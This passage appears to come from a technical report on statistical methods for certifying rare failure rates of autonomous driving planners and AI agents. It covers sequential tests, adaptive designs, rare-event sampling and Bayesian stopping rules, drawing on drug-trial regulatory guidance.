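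N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues present in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), is fully anytime-valid. It bets on the difference between two policies' scores and adjusts the stake as results come in. The researchers applied it and three other sequential methods to existing results from five simulated tasks, with 200 runs per policy on each task, or 2,000 in all. When each run counted only as a success or a failure, the four methods saved 25–35% of the runs. Giving partial credit for completed steps raised N-SCORE's saving to about 70%.

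How a method sets its stakes can greatly affect the number of trials it needs. On artificial success-or-failure data, N-SCORE needed about 118 trials on average, while a general betting method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, designed to estimate an average rather than compare two, needed 225. The main theorem in the N-SCORE paper claims too much. It limits the probability that there was no improvement, given that the test reported one, but the proof sketch relies on Ville's inequality, which limits only the probability of reporting an improvement when there is none.

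*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to ranking many policies, using more than 7,000 runs of over 20 policies. It chooses which policy to test next and keeps the chance of any wrong ordering within 10%. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than a method that divides the allowed chance of error among all pairs of policies. It can also use predictions from a simulator to decide where to start. In one case the predictions barely correlated with the real scores (0.05), but the guarantee still held and the number of trials was similar to that without predictions.

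These experiments compare policies at ordinary success rates, and none certifies that failures are rare. AnyRank's main benchmark has average scores from 0.05 to 0.46. The closest to a rare event is a cube-stacking task in the STEP study, where one policy never succeeded in 500 trials and the other succeeded in 3%. STEP needed 225 trials of each policy to distinguish them, and the anytime-valid method needed 329.

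The planner's required bound is thirty times lower than that 3%. The savings from partial credit don't apply here either, because a score that includes near misses would support a claim about the average score instead of the failure probability. A sequential test can stop early when one policy is plainly better than another, but even a planner that never fails has to complete 4,603 runs.

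## Changing the plan between segments

After seeing the results of 2,000 runs, the developer may want a longer campaign, more night scenarios or a different definition of failure. In a group-sequential plan, the developer uses the results only to decide whether to run the next segment. In an *adaptive design*, the developer can also use them to change the later segments' length, choice of scenarios or pass rule. The US drug regulator's guidance, FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), uses the term more broadly to include group-sequential plans.

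Such changes can make the results much less reliable if the final analysis ignores them. FDA cites a 1995 result by Proschan and Hunsberger that the probability of a false positive can more than double when investigators choose a trial's final size after one look at the treatment effect and then apply the usual test. Halving the significance level to allow for two analyses is therefore not enough. Statisticians have two main ways to keep the probability of a false positive within the chosen limit.

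### Giving each segment its own p-value

Bauer and Köhne published the first method, the *combination test*, in 1994. Each segment gets a separate p-value, and the developer fixes the rule for combining them before testing starts. With two segments, whose p-values are P₁ and P₂, the planner passes if

P₁ × P₂ ≤ exp(−χ² / 2),

where χ² is the value that a chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom exceeds with probability alpha. For an alpha of 1%, the product has to be at most 0.00131.

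This is Fisher's method, applied so that the design of the second segment can depend on the results of the first. Whatever the first segment showed, and whatever test the developer then chose, an unacceptable planner has at most a 5% chance of producing a P₂ below 0.05, at most a 1% chance of producing a P₂ below 0.01, and so on. The second segment can therefore have any length, as long as the developer fixes its design before running it.

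The *inverse-normal method* converts the p-values to normal scores and adds them with weights:

w₁ × Φ⁻¹(1 − P₁) + w₂ × Φ⁻¹(1 − P₂) ≥ 2.326, with w₁² + w₂² = 1.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and 2.326 is the threshold for 1%. The weights usually come from the planned lengths. For segments of 2,000 and 2,603 runs, they are 0.659 and 0.752. They stay the same even if the second segment turns out twice as long, so each of its runs then counts for less than a run in the first segment. If the weights were based on the actual lengths, they would depend on the first segment's results, and the threshold of 2.326 would no longer be correct.

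### Preserving the chance of a false pass

Müller and Schäfer's *conditional error principle* (2001) starts from the original plan. At the moment of the change, the developer calculates

conditional error = probability that a borderline planner would still pass under the original plan, given the results so far.

After the first segment, the developer may replace the rest of the campaign with any test whose probability of false acceptance is no higher than the original plan's conditional error, meaning its probability of false acceptance given the first segment's results. Averaged over all possible first-segment results, the conditional error equals the original plan's overall error, which is at most alpha. The new plan's overall error is therefore also at most alpha.

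Suppose the failure-free test has reached run 2,000 without a failure. The probability that a borderline planner completes the remaining 2,603 runs without failing is 0.999²⁶⁰³, or 7.4%. (In the betting version of the test, the capital at this point is 7.4, out of the 100 needed.) The developer may now replace those 2,603 runs with 4,264 runs in which one failure is allowed, because a borderline planner also has a 7.4% chance of passing that test. A borderline planner had a 13.5% chance of reaching run 2,000 without a failure, so the overall probability of false acceptance is still 1%.

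A developer might want to make this change after several near misses. At that point, a planner with p = 0.0001 has a 93% chance of passing with the change and a 77% chance without it. The developer is allowed to consider the near misses when deciding, because the remaining runs are independent of them.

The position of a failure now matters, although it didn't when the developer pooled segments under a fixed plan. A planner with one failure in 6,264 runs passes if the failure came after run 2,000 and is rejected if it came before. The ordinary 99% upper bound for that result is 0.00106, slightly above the required bound. An assessor who sees only the totals would therefore conclude that the planner had not passed, so the developer has to report the original plan, the change and when it happened.

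If one of the first 2,000 runs has failed, the campaign can no longer pass the failure-free test. The conditional error is zero, so no valid redesign can let the campaign pass. A developer who then switches to the 6,636-run test because it allows one failure raises false acceptance from 1.00% to 1.26%. If the campaign had begun as the 6,636-run test, its conditional error after one failure in the first 2,000 runs would be 0.97%. The developer could then switch to any new test of the remaining runs whose false acceptance probability is at most 0.97%.

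The table shows how many more failure-free runs the planner needs, at an alpha of 1%, if the developer decides at run 2,000 to finish with a clean segment.

| Rule fixed before testing | No failure in first 2,000 | One failure in first 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free test, 4,603 runs | 2,603 | cannot pass |
| Test allowing one failure, 6,636 runs | 2,907 | 4,636 |
| Product of p-values | 4,636 | 5,734 |
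| Inverse-normal, planned weights | about 4,090 | about 6,230 |

Both combination tests require more testing here than the conditional error of the one-failure test, whether or not a failure has occurred, because rare failures produce coarse p-values. This coarseness also weakened Fisher's method on the three segments without failures. A developer who counts failures does better to start with an exact plan that allows at least one failure, and to base any later change on that plan's conditional error.

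### Changes that keep the claim

Extending the campaign does not change the claim. The conditional error determines whether the extension is allowed and how long it must be.

Moving runs towards a weak scenario family also keeps the claim valid, provided the test still covers everything else adequately. Suppose unlit junctions make up 5% of the operational distribution, and the developer gives them half of the remaining 2,603 runs. That leaves about 1,300 runs for the other 95% of traffic. A borderline planner whose failures all occur in that 95% would complete the second segment without a failure 25% of the time instead of 7.4%, raising overall false acceptance to 3.4%.

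The developer can avoid this by adding junction runs without removing any other runs. The second segment then has its original runs, about 2,473 elsewhere and 130 at junctions, plus the extra junction runs. If a failure in the extra runs also rejects the planner, they can only make the test stricter. Shifting the balance without adding runs requires weighting the results, as in adaptive scenario sampling.

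### Changes that replace the claim

Dropping a scenario class changes what p means. Suppose snow makes up 2% of scenarios, and the planner fails in 5% of snow scenarios and no others, so p is 0.001. If the developer drops snow after 2,000 clean runs, the planner is certain to pass the remaining runs. Its overall chance of passing is therefore the 13.5% chance that it gets through the first 2,000 runs without failing, and a pass provides very little evidence about how it performs in snow.

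The developer can openly narrow the claim to "scenarios without snow", but may still exceed the error budget if they used the results to choose which class to drop. Suppose a planner fails in one scenario in a thousand in each of ten equally common classes. If the failures in the first 2,000 runs all fall in one class, the developer drops that class and continues until 4,603 runs from the other nine are clean. If those first runs have no failures, the developer continues the original test. The planner is unacceptable under every version of the claim, but it passes the test for one of them 2.8% of the time. FDA describes the same mistake in clinical trials where investigators pick the more promising patient group halfway through and then test the treatment in that group using data that include the first half.

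One remedy is to list all the possible claims beforehand and divide the 1% error budget equally among them. Here there are eleven: the full claim and, for each of the ten classes that might be dropped, a claim covering the remaining scenarios. Each claim then needs 7,000 clean runs within its own range of scenarios, and runs from before the change can count.

Redefining failure after seeing the results is less of a problem if the possible definitions lie on one scale. Suppose the developer of a record-clearing agent scores each episode by the number of protected records the agent deletes, and the highest score in 4,603 episodes is three. The developer may then claim, at 99% confidence, that the agent deletes more than three in fewer than one episode in 1,000, even though the results determined the threshold of three. The developer makes a false claim only if all 4,603 episodes stay at or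 below the highest threshold for which such a claim is false, and the probability of that is at most 1%. A claim about more than three deletions is weaker than "never deletes a protected record", and a customer may have no use for it.

The argument fails for exemptions invented after reading the logs. One deletion might not count because the agent restored the record from a backup, and another because the request was badly worded. These exemptions do not lie on a scale, and with enough of them a bad agent can always end up with no counted failures.

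### What drug regulators require

FDA expects investigators to specify, before the trial begins, the number and timing of interim analyses, the kind of change, the statistical method and the rule for making the change. It strongly discourages unplanned changes based on interim comparisons unless the investigators discuss them with the agency first. The conditional error principle is mathematically more permissive because it also covers unforeseen changes. But it requires a complete original plan, and it doesn't correct the estimate of how well the treatment works, which regulators also want to be reliable.

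ICH's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), from the council through which drug regulators and industry agree common rules, covers only planned changes. Investigators should limit the number of these changes and justify them. For changes in trial size, the guideline recommends methods such as combination tests with weights fixed in advance, because these stay valid even if the monitoring committee departs from the expected rule. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that companies objected to the burden of justification. The guideline was still a draft after the council's June 2026 meeting. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists only one final guideline, on good clinical practice.

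Both documents restrict who may see interim results. ICH wants access limited to an independent committee and a separate group of statisticians, preferably from outside the company. If the company gets access, it has to record who saw what. The change itself can also reveal the results, because someone who knows the rule and the new trial size can infer the interim effect. ICH therefore suggests allowing only a few possible sizes.

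### When developers test their own systems

Some reasons for keeping interim results secret are weaker in simulation than in clinical trials. Patients may drop out and doctors may recruit differently when they hear of poor interim results, but a frozen planner drives the same way whatever its developers know. People still decide which runs are invalid, whether a contact was a collision and when to alter the plan. Staff who don't know the running total can make the scoring and exclusion decisions.

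The total can be hard to hide. In a failure-free test that stops at the first failure, anyone who sees that the campaign is still running at run 2,000 knows that there have been no failures. The developer could run every campaign to its planned end, which wastes compute on planners that have already failed, or accept that the total is public and restrict what people can do with it.

Drug trials that compare two groups also have a protection that test campaigns lack, because investigators can pool the groups' outcomes before deciding on a change. In a trial of the head-injury drug Eliprodil, investigators looked at the outcomes without separating drug from placebo and raised the number of patients from 400 to 450. FDA considers well-specified changes of this kind to have little or no effect on the error rate, since pooled outcomes reveal little about whether the drug works. A test campaign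 has only one group, so its pooled failure count is the result itself. For the same reason, FDA's guidance treats any look at the outcomes of a single-group trial as a look at comparative results. A developer can still change the plan based on machine time, cost and other facts that carry no information about failures.

A developer can check the error rate of a complicated test plan by simulation. For drug trials, FDA recommends simulating the whole trial many times under the assumption that the drug doesn't work, and notes that 100,000 repetitions give the error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. For a planner, a short program can do the equivalent without simulating any driving. It draws failures with probability 0.001, applies the plan's rules for changes and counts the passes. With 100,000 repetitions and a true error rate of 1%, the estimate is accurate to about 0.06 percentage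 points. The program should also try planners whose failures cluster in one scenario class, because the junction and snow examples go wrong for those planners.

A developer who knows a simulator's random seeds can also run the next segment in secret and then choose a plan to suit the results. This abuse hardly exists in medicine, because patients can't go through a trial twice. Suppose that at run 2,000 the developer has already seen the next 4,264 results and picks whichever rule passes, the original or the replacement that allows one failure. The probability of false acceptance rises from 1% to 1.5%, although each rule is valid on its own.

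Long agent episodes can unintentionally leak information in a similar way. FDA warns against deciding how a trial continues based on early signs from patients whose outcomes are still pending, unless the analysis accounts for this. A team that reads the partial log of an unfinished episode may likewise see that the agent is heading for a failure. Episodes already under way when the rule changes should therefore stay under the original rule, or the team should not read their logs until it has settled the new one.

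An outside assessor can prevent rehearsals by holding the seeds. The developer deposits the frozen build and the plan, and the assessor releases the seeds for one segment at a time. If the developer wants a change, the assessor records it with the date and the results so far before drawing the seeds for the next segment. A developer without an assessor can take its seeds from public random numbers generated after the plan is on record, such as a lottery draw on a date named in advance.

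## Combining stages of rare-event sampling

Claims much stricter than the planner's are out of reach for plain simulation, which draws every scenario at its real frequency. Showing that a system fails less than once in a hundred million runs, at 99% confidence, takes about 460 million clean runs. Measuring a small probability takes more runs than bounding it. After n runs, the relative standard error of a plain estimate is

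√((1 − p) / (n × p)),

so measuring a p of 0.00001 with a standard error of 10% takes about 10 million runs, or 38 years on one machine at two minutes each. *Rare-event sampling* steers the simulator towards failures and corrects the result for the steering. Developers usually improve the steering in stages, using the results of earlier runs, and the way they combine those stages can make p look smaller than it is.

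### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the developer draws scenarios from a distribution q that produces more failures than the operational distribution. Each failure then counts with a weight,

w = (probability of the scenario in real use) / (probability of the scenario under q),

and the estimate of p is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs. Suppose pedestrians in the dark make up 1% of real scenarios and the developer gives them half of the runs. A failure in one of those runs counts as 0.02 of a failure, and a failure in any other run counts as 1.98.

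The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it equals p on average over many repetitions, as long as q can produce every scenario in which the planner might fail. If q leaves out snow, weighting cannot account for failures in snow. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If a planner with p = 0.001 fails only in scenarios with pedestrians in the dark, this q reduces the variance about fiftyfold. If all its failures happen in other scenarios, the variance roughly doubles.

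Importance sampling also can't shorten the failure-free test unless the developer knows something about where failures can occur. If the operational distribution is divided into 1,000 groups of scenarios, each with a probability of 0.001, any q must give at least one group a probability of 0.001 or less. A planner that always fails in that group and never elsewhere has a failure probability exactly at the required bound. That planner is at least as likely to complete 4,603 runs from q without a failure as 4,603 ordinary runs.

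### Approaching a failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting*, also called subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. The developer chooses a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and a series of increasingly severe levels. The failure probability is then a product:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level).

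The first stage runs ordinary scenarios. The second takes those that reached level 1, makes small random changes to them and keeps the changed versions that still reach that level, using a rule that preserves their relative frequencies in real use. Later stages repeat this at higher levels. Six factors of 0.1, for example, multiply to give a p of 0.000001. With 1,000 independent runs for each factor, the relative standard error would be 23%, and plain simulation would need more than 18 million runs to match it.

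The runs are not independent in practice, because each new scenario resembles the one it came from. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that the precision depends on how quickly the random changes lead away from the starting scenarios. A type of crash can also disappear from the campaign if none of its near misses survives the early stages.

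The same method can work for the agent that clears out customer records. One possible level is the point at which the instruction about legal holds drops out of its working context. Suppose this happens in 20 of 1,000 episodes. The developer saves the agent's complete state each time and runs 50 continuations from each saved state. If the agent deletes protected records in 40 of those 1,000 continuations, the estimate is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.0008. Plain simulation would need about 17,000 full episodes for the same precision, or fewer if continuations from the same state tend to have the same outcome.

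The product equals p only if every failure passes through every level. An agent can ignore an instruction that is still in its context and delete the records without reaching this level. The estimate of 0.0008 leaves out those failures.

### When each stage learns from the last

After a stage of importance sampling, the developer can use the failures found to choose a better q for the next stage. If each run's weight uses the q that generated it, the new stage's estimate still equals p on average, whatever the earlier results were. An average of the stages' estimates is therefore also unbiased, provided the developer fixes each stage's share of the average in advance. Later stages can have larger shares because their q should be better, and the first stages can have a share of zero.

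Using the results to set each stage's share can give too much weight to a stage that missed an important type of failure. Statisticians often weight estimates by their precision, which works well when they know the true variances. In rare-event sampling, they have to estimate the variances from the same runs, and a stage that missed such failures looks very precise.

Suppose a planner has two failure modes. Mode A has a probability of 0.000001, and q produces it in half of all runs. Mode B has a probability of 0.000009, but q produces it only once in 100,000 runs, so p is 0.00001. Mode B has a 90% chance of never occurring in a stage of 10,000 runs. The estimate is then about 0.000001, a tenth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of 1%. If mode B occurs once, that failure has a weight of 0.9 and raises the estimate to 0.000091, about nine times the true value. The average over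 many stages is correct, but almost no single stage comes close to it.

The table shows what happens when the developer combines stages of 10,000 runs with this q. All the figures are calculated.

| How the developer combines the runs | Average estimate | Chance of an estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| One stage only | 0.00001 | 90% |
| Ten stages, equal shares | 0.00001 | 37% |
| Ten stages, shares by estimated precision | 0.000001 | almost 100% |
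| More stages until the estimated relative error is below 10% | 0.0000019 | 90% |

The estimated variance of a stage with a mode B failure is about 80 million times that of a stage without one, so precision weighting gives the stage with the failure almost no weight. The combined estimate would be noticeably higher only if all ten stages included mode B. Adding stages would not help with precision weighting, but with equal weights the estimate eventually settles at the right value. The stopping rule in the last row is a form of optional stopping, and it ends nine campaigns in ten after the first stage because the error looks small when mode B is missed.

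Equal shares still leave a 37% chance of missing mode B, and a developer with one campaign can't average over repetitions. A simple protection is to draw a fixed part of every stage from the operational distribution and count those runs separately. If half of 10,000 runs are operational and none of them fails in any way other than mode A, as defined beforehand, the 99% upper bound on all other failures is 0.00092. This bound is roughly 900 times the estimate of 0.000001. It just meets the planner's requirement but can't support a claim of one in 100,000. The targeted runs measure mode A very precisely but do almost nothing to rule out other failures.

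### Stopping after a set number of failures

In plain simulation, a developer can safely continue until a set number of failures has occurred. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, compared several 95% confidence intervals for a failure probability of one in a million. The table shows how often three of them contained the true value.

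| Plan | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, 5 failures expected | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| Fixed length, 30 failures expected | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Stop at the 5th failure | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% |

The number of failures is fixed in the last row, so its exact interval uses the distribution of the number of runs. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the confidence level has to hold. They also consider the normal approximation reliable, though without a guarantee, if testing continues until about 30 failures.

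For planning, a campaign that stops at the second failure is equivalent to the 6,636-run test that allows one failure. But because the campaign always ends on a failure, dividing failures by runs overestimates the failure rate on average, by about 25% if testing stops at the fifth failure. This estimate therefore errs on the cautious side, unlike one from a campaign that stops when the error looks small. Subtracting one from both the number of failures and the number of runs removes the bias.

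This advice doesn't apply to importance sampling. In the example with two failure modes, 30 failures occur within about 60 runs, and all of them are almost certainly mode A.

### What certifiable methods assume

Arief and colleagues prove that a missed failure mode can go undetected in this way even when the estimator is unbiased. In their theorem, a system fails if a normally distributed quantity goes too far in either direction, but q is centred on only one of the two limits. Suppose that limit is 4 standard deviations from the mean and the other is 3.6. The estimate then settles at about a sixth of the true probability, with an apparent relative error of about 2% after 10,000 runs. The sampler reaches the other limit about once in 70 trillion runs, and a failure there would have a weight of more than five billion.

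Experiments in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) show the same problem in standard methods. One of these, the *cross-entropy method*, repeatedly moves q towards the most dangerous scenarios found so far. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, a simple form of this method found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though their apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Estimates from an adaptive form of splitting were 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well when q could have two centres, but a developer usually doesn't know how many are needed.

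Their remedy, Deep-PrAE, produces an upper bound on p in two stages. It assumes that failures are *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that if a scenario causes a failure, so does every scenario at least as extreme in every respect.

1. The first stage runs scenarios from any sampler and labels them as failures or non-failures. Under the assumption, each safe scenario proves that all milder ones are safe too.
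2. A neural network learns a boundary around the failures. The method then moves that boundary outwards until every scenario not proven safe lies on the failure side.
3. An optimisation program searches the enlarged region for its *dominating points*, the most probable scenario in each part of the region.
4. The second stage draws new runs around all of these points and estimates the probability of the whole enlarged region.

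Because that region contains every real failure, its probability is at least p. A poorly trained network loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The first-stage runs determine only the region and q, so missing a failure there can't make the final estimate look more precise than it is.

The certificate limits the chance that the estimate falls below p by more than a chosen fraction. Under the certificate, the number of runs needed grows slowly as failures become rarer, roughly as a power of log(1/p). This growth rate doesn't give the number of runs a particular planner needs, so a developer still has to work that out.

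Arief and colleagues also tested a simulated car that followed a human-driven one for 60 seconds while the leading car changed its acceleration at random every four seconds. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Deep-PrAE gave upper and lower bounds on the crash probability, and in one setting it used 42 dominating points where a simpler version needed 5,644. The true crash probability was unknown, so the experiment could show only that the bounds were consistent with other estimates. Arief and colleagues describe this task as only close to monotone, and they offer no guarantee for tasks that are not monotone. This version of the method also assumes normally distributed inputs, although the theory extends to some other distributions.

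Real driving software may well violate the monotonicity assumption. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, define an autopilot as *rational* if passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones. Most of the eight open autopilots they examined lacked this property or a related one, determinacy. Determinacy concerns whether an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from the states along the way. Rationality differs from orthogonal monotonicity, but a failure of either has a similar effect here. Suppose a planner avoids the car ahead when it brakes in an emergency but hits it when it brakes moderately. One safe run with emergency braking would then wrongly mark the moderate case as safe, and the supposed upper bound could lie below p.

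### A motorway with hundreds of random inputs

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) published an early large application in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. Six cars, one of them under test, drove along 2 km of simulated Californian motorway. Each scenario had more than 400 random inputs, including the cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 settings of the neural network that controlled the other cars. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

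The researchers ran 100 rounds of the cross-entropy method, with 5,000 scenarios per round, on a planner that relied on laser scans. In the main setting, each round moved the sampling distribution q towards the most dangerous 1% of scenarios. The researchers then fixed the best q and estimated the probability from 100,000 new runs. They left the learning runs out of the estimate, which avoids the bias that comes from weighting stages by their apparent precision.

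In O'Kelly and colleagues' experiments, q produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For the laser-based planner, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. But learning q had taken 500,000 runs, so the whole procedure needed fewer runs than plain simulation for the same precision only where the variance fell more than sixfold. At the strictest threshold for which they list estimates, it fell about two and a half times, so plain simulation would have needed fewer runs. For a second, camera-based planner, learning q took only 20,000 runs.

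Their results also allow a rough check for missed failures. For the laser-based planner, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than 1.3 million plain runs at three of the four thresholds. For the camera-based planner, the estimate was lower at all four. The largest gap for each planner was about 2.5 standard errors. Chance may explain this pattern, since the estimates at different thresholds share the same runs, but a sampler that misses some dangerous scenarios would also produce it.

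Having many inputs makes the weights hard to control, because each weight is a product with one factor per input. If q shifts each of 404 independent normal inputs by a tenth of a standard deviation, 10,000 weighted runs estimate the frequency of an unrelated event about as well as 180 plain runs. If it shifts each input by a fifth, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to less than one plain run. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore restricted how far q could move, which also limits how much time the method can save.

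Practitioners still see high-dimensional scenario spaces as a problem. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent research with 21 practitioners at a car maker, focusing on driving systems in which a learned model handles the whole task from sensor data to driving commands. One of the methods, published by Ji and colleagues in 2025, learns the distribution of car-following scenarios from real traffic and estimates the failure probability by subset simulation. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that high dimensionality was a key limitation. Even simple cases need many parameters, and the practitioners found it unclear which ones the published studies include.

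They also said, about another method, that many of their scenarios are recordings they can't freely modify. Importance sampling requires scenarios that the developer can vary and whose real frequencies are known. This applies just as strictly to the record-clearing agent. If requests involving a legal hold make up 3% of real use and the developer assumes 1%, the estimated probability of failures in such requests is a third of what it should be, however many runs the campaign has.

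### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

Of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues selected, 16 are mainly about generating critical scenarios. Most of their methods search for failures without estimating how often they would occur in real use. Such a search can use any hint about where failures lie, try hundreds of variations on one near miss and stop at the first crash, so its failure rate, like that of WM-Cov's selected runs, cannot be used to estimate p.

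A search can, however, disprove a safety claim. Suppose it finds that the planner always fails when a low sun shines on a wet road, and a few fresh runs confirm this. If such conditions make up 0.2% of the operational distribution, p is at least 0.002, and the planner misses its required bound. A search that finds nothing doesn't support any bound, because nobody knows how likely it was to find a failure that exists. The results of a search can still help choose q for a later stage of importance sampling, as long as the estimate comes from new runs.

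Some crashes that a search finds are unavoidable. According to Li and colleagues, most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the tested vehicle can physically do, so they create situations it could not have handled. A developer looking for faults to repair can set those crashes aside, but anyone estimating p has to specify in the plan whether they count as failures.

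## Whether Bayesian conclusions depend on when testing stops

Group-sequential, adaptive and anytime-valid plans all limit the chance that an unacceptable planner passes. That chance depends on what the developer would have done if the results had been different, so the reasons for stopping matter. A Bayesian analysis instead calculates the probability, given the results, that this planner's p is below 0.001. Many Bayesian statisticians hold that this probability does not depend on why testing stopped. If so, a developer can split a campaign anywhere, check the results every day and stop at any time without correction.

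The analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about p before testing. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the results, then rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1. After k failures in n runs, this gives the *posterior*:

posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

### How the stopping rule cancels

The argument for ignoring the stopping rule has three steps:

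1. The results affect the posterior only through the likelihood, and the rescaling removes any constant factor in it.
2. A stopping rule that uses only the recorded results changes the likelihood by no more than a constant factor.
3. The same runs therefore lead to the same posterior, however the developer split the campaign.

Suppose the planner has one failure in 6,636 runs. If the developer fixed that total in advance, the failure could have occurred in any run, and the likelihood is 6,636 × p × (1 − p)⁶⁶³⁵. If the developer planned 4,603 runs and extended the test after a failure, the failure must have occurred in the first 4,603, and the likelihood is 4,603 × p × (1 − p)⁶⁶³⁵. The two likelihoods differ only in the leading number, which cancels when the posterior is calculated. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior probability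 that p is below 0.001 is 99.0% in both cases. The probability of false acceptance, however, is 1.0% for the fixed test and 1.6% for the extended one.

In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) call this the *stopping rule principle*. They trace it to George Barnard, who argued in the 1940s that an experimenter's intentions should not affect the conclusions. They also quote Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who wrote in 1963 that the irrelevance of stopping rules "restores a simplicity and freedom to experimental design".

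Berger and Wolpert use a story to show why it is odd for a conclusion to depend on the stopping rule. A scientist's 100 observations have a mean 2.0 standard errors from zero, which appears significant at the 5% level. But the scientist tells a statistician that a non-significant result would have led to another 100 observations, so the threshold rises to 2.18 and the result is no longer significant. The scientist takes the second 100, and the combined result is 2.2, above the threshold. The statistician then asks what would have happened if this result had also fallen short, and the scientist says that taking more observations would have depended on a grant renewal. Significance now depends on the renewal too, so the scientist asks the funder to refuse it. Similarly, if a developer's next segment depends on next month's compute budget, so does the significance of the results already collected.

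In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule. He saw this as a weakness of Bayesian methods, because an investigator can deliberately stop when the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis. Armitage later helped to calculate how repeatedly testing accumulating data increases false positives.

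### Reasons that never reach the record

The constant factor cancels only if, given the recorded results, the decision to stop does not depend on the unknown quantity p, a condition that Berger and Wolpert include. Suppose an engineer watches the runs live and kills the job when a collision looks inevitable, so that the last run is never scored. The record contains 4,602 clean runs, and a uniform prior gives a posterior of 99%. If the engineer had let the last run finish and it had ended in a collision, the posterior would be 94.4%. An engineer who stops because the same build has just crashed on a test track also leaves out evidence about p. Adding the missing evidence to the data fixes the problem in either case.

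The argument fails at its first step if the assessor chooses the prior after an interim look, because the results then affect the posterior through the prior as well as the likelihood. The assessor therefore has to record the prior before the first run. Suppose instead that the planner completes 2,301 clean runs, and the assessor writes a prior that reflects them and applies it to the whole campaign. Those runs then count twice, and the posterior probability comes out at 99%, although with a uniform prior they support only 90%.

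A stopping rule can still legitimately affect the prior. A plan that allows for five failures suggests that the developer expects some, and an assessor may take this into account before testing begins. According to Gelman (2014), the stopping rule also matters in Bayesian model checking. For example, an assessor may check whether p stayed constant by simulating campaigns with a constant p and comparing them with the real one. The simulated campaigns have to follow the same stopping rule as the real one.

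### Calibrated for whom?

Even with a complete record and a prior fixed in advance, the 99% has a limited meaning. If each planner's p is drawn at random from the prior, and the assessor passes a planner whenever its posterior probability of being acceptable reaches 99%, then at least 99% of the planners that pass are acceptable, however often the assessor checks the results. De Heide and Grünwald call this *prior calibration*, and Rouder (2014) found in simulations that it holds under optional stopping. The odds remained accurate when experiments stopped at odds of ten to one for either hypothesis or after 25 observations.

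The guarantee is an average over the prior, so it does not apply to a planner whose failure rate is exactly at the required bound. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the planner meets the bound reaches 99% after 4,602 runs with no failures, or 6,635 runs with one. For each number of failures, this is one run fewer than the corresponding fixed test requires. An assessor who checks daily and stops at 99% is therefore following almost exactly the naive rule for extending a failed test, and passes too many borderline planners for the same reason.

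The average can also hide a mismatch between the prior and the planners that developers submit. A uniform prior gives 99.9% of its probability to values of p above 0.001, and most planners with such values would fail within a few dozen runs. Developers tend to submit planners close to the bound. In the artificial population made up almost entirely of borderline planners, most of those that passed were unacceptable, regardless of the posterior computed from a uniform prior.

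Berger and Wolpert reply that the stopping rule misleads only someone who judges by frequencies. They add that an assessor who suspects an effect is exactly zero can assign some prior probability to that value. An average three standard errors from zero after 10,000 observations then leaves zero quite plausible. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, similarly write that a researcher who waits for the evidence to favour a false hypothesis will probably never see that happen. This is true when the prior gives the exact true value some probability. A uniform prior on p gives zero probability to the exact value 0.001, so the borderline planner's posterior eventually reaches 99%.

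De Heide and Grünwald showed in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017) that whether the stopping rule can be ignored also depends on where the prior comes from. They repeated Rouder's simulations with a standard prior for comparing averages, but fixed the true effect at one plausible value instead of drawing it from the prior. The odds were slightly off with ten observations, but when experiments stopped once the odds reached ten to one, the odds from those that stopped early were considerably overstated.

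Their most robust priors keep the odds accurate for every true value, but such priors exist only for certain background quantities, such as an unknown variance, and never for the quantity under test. A fixed prior on p, such as the uniform one, keeps its calibration only on average. Priors whose form depends on the design do worse, because a change in the stopping rule changes the prior itself. The *Jeffreys prior*, a common default that statisticians derive from the design of the experiment, is one of these. For a campaign of fixed length it is proportional to

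1 / √(p(1 − p)),

and for a campaign that stops at a set number of failures it is proportional to

1 / (p√(1 − p)).

If the second failure comes at run 8,000, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 0.001 is 0.7% with the first formula and 0.3% with the second, although the runs are identical. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that assessors can ignore optional stopping only if their prior expresses beliefs they would bet on.

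### Five hundred looks at one trial

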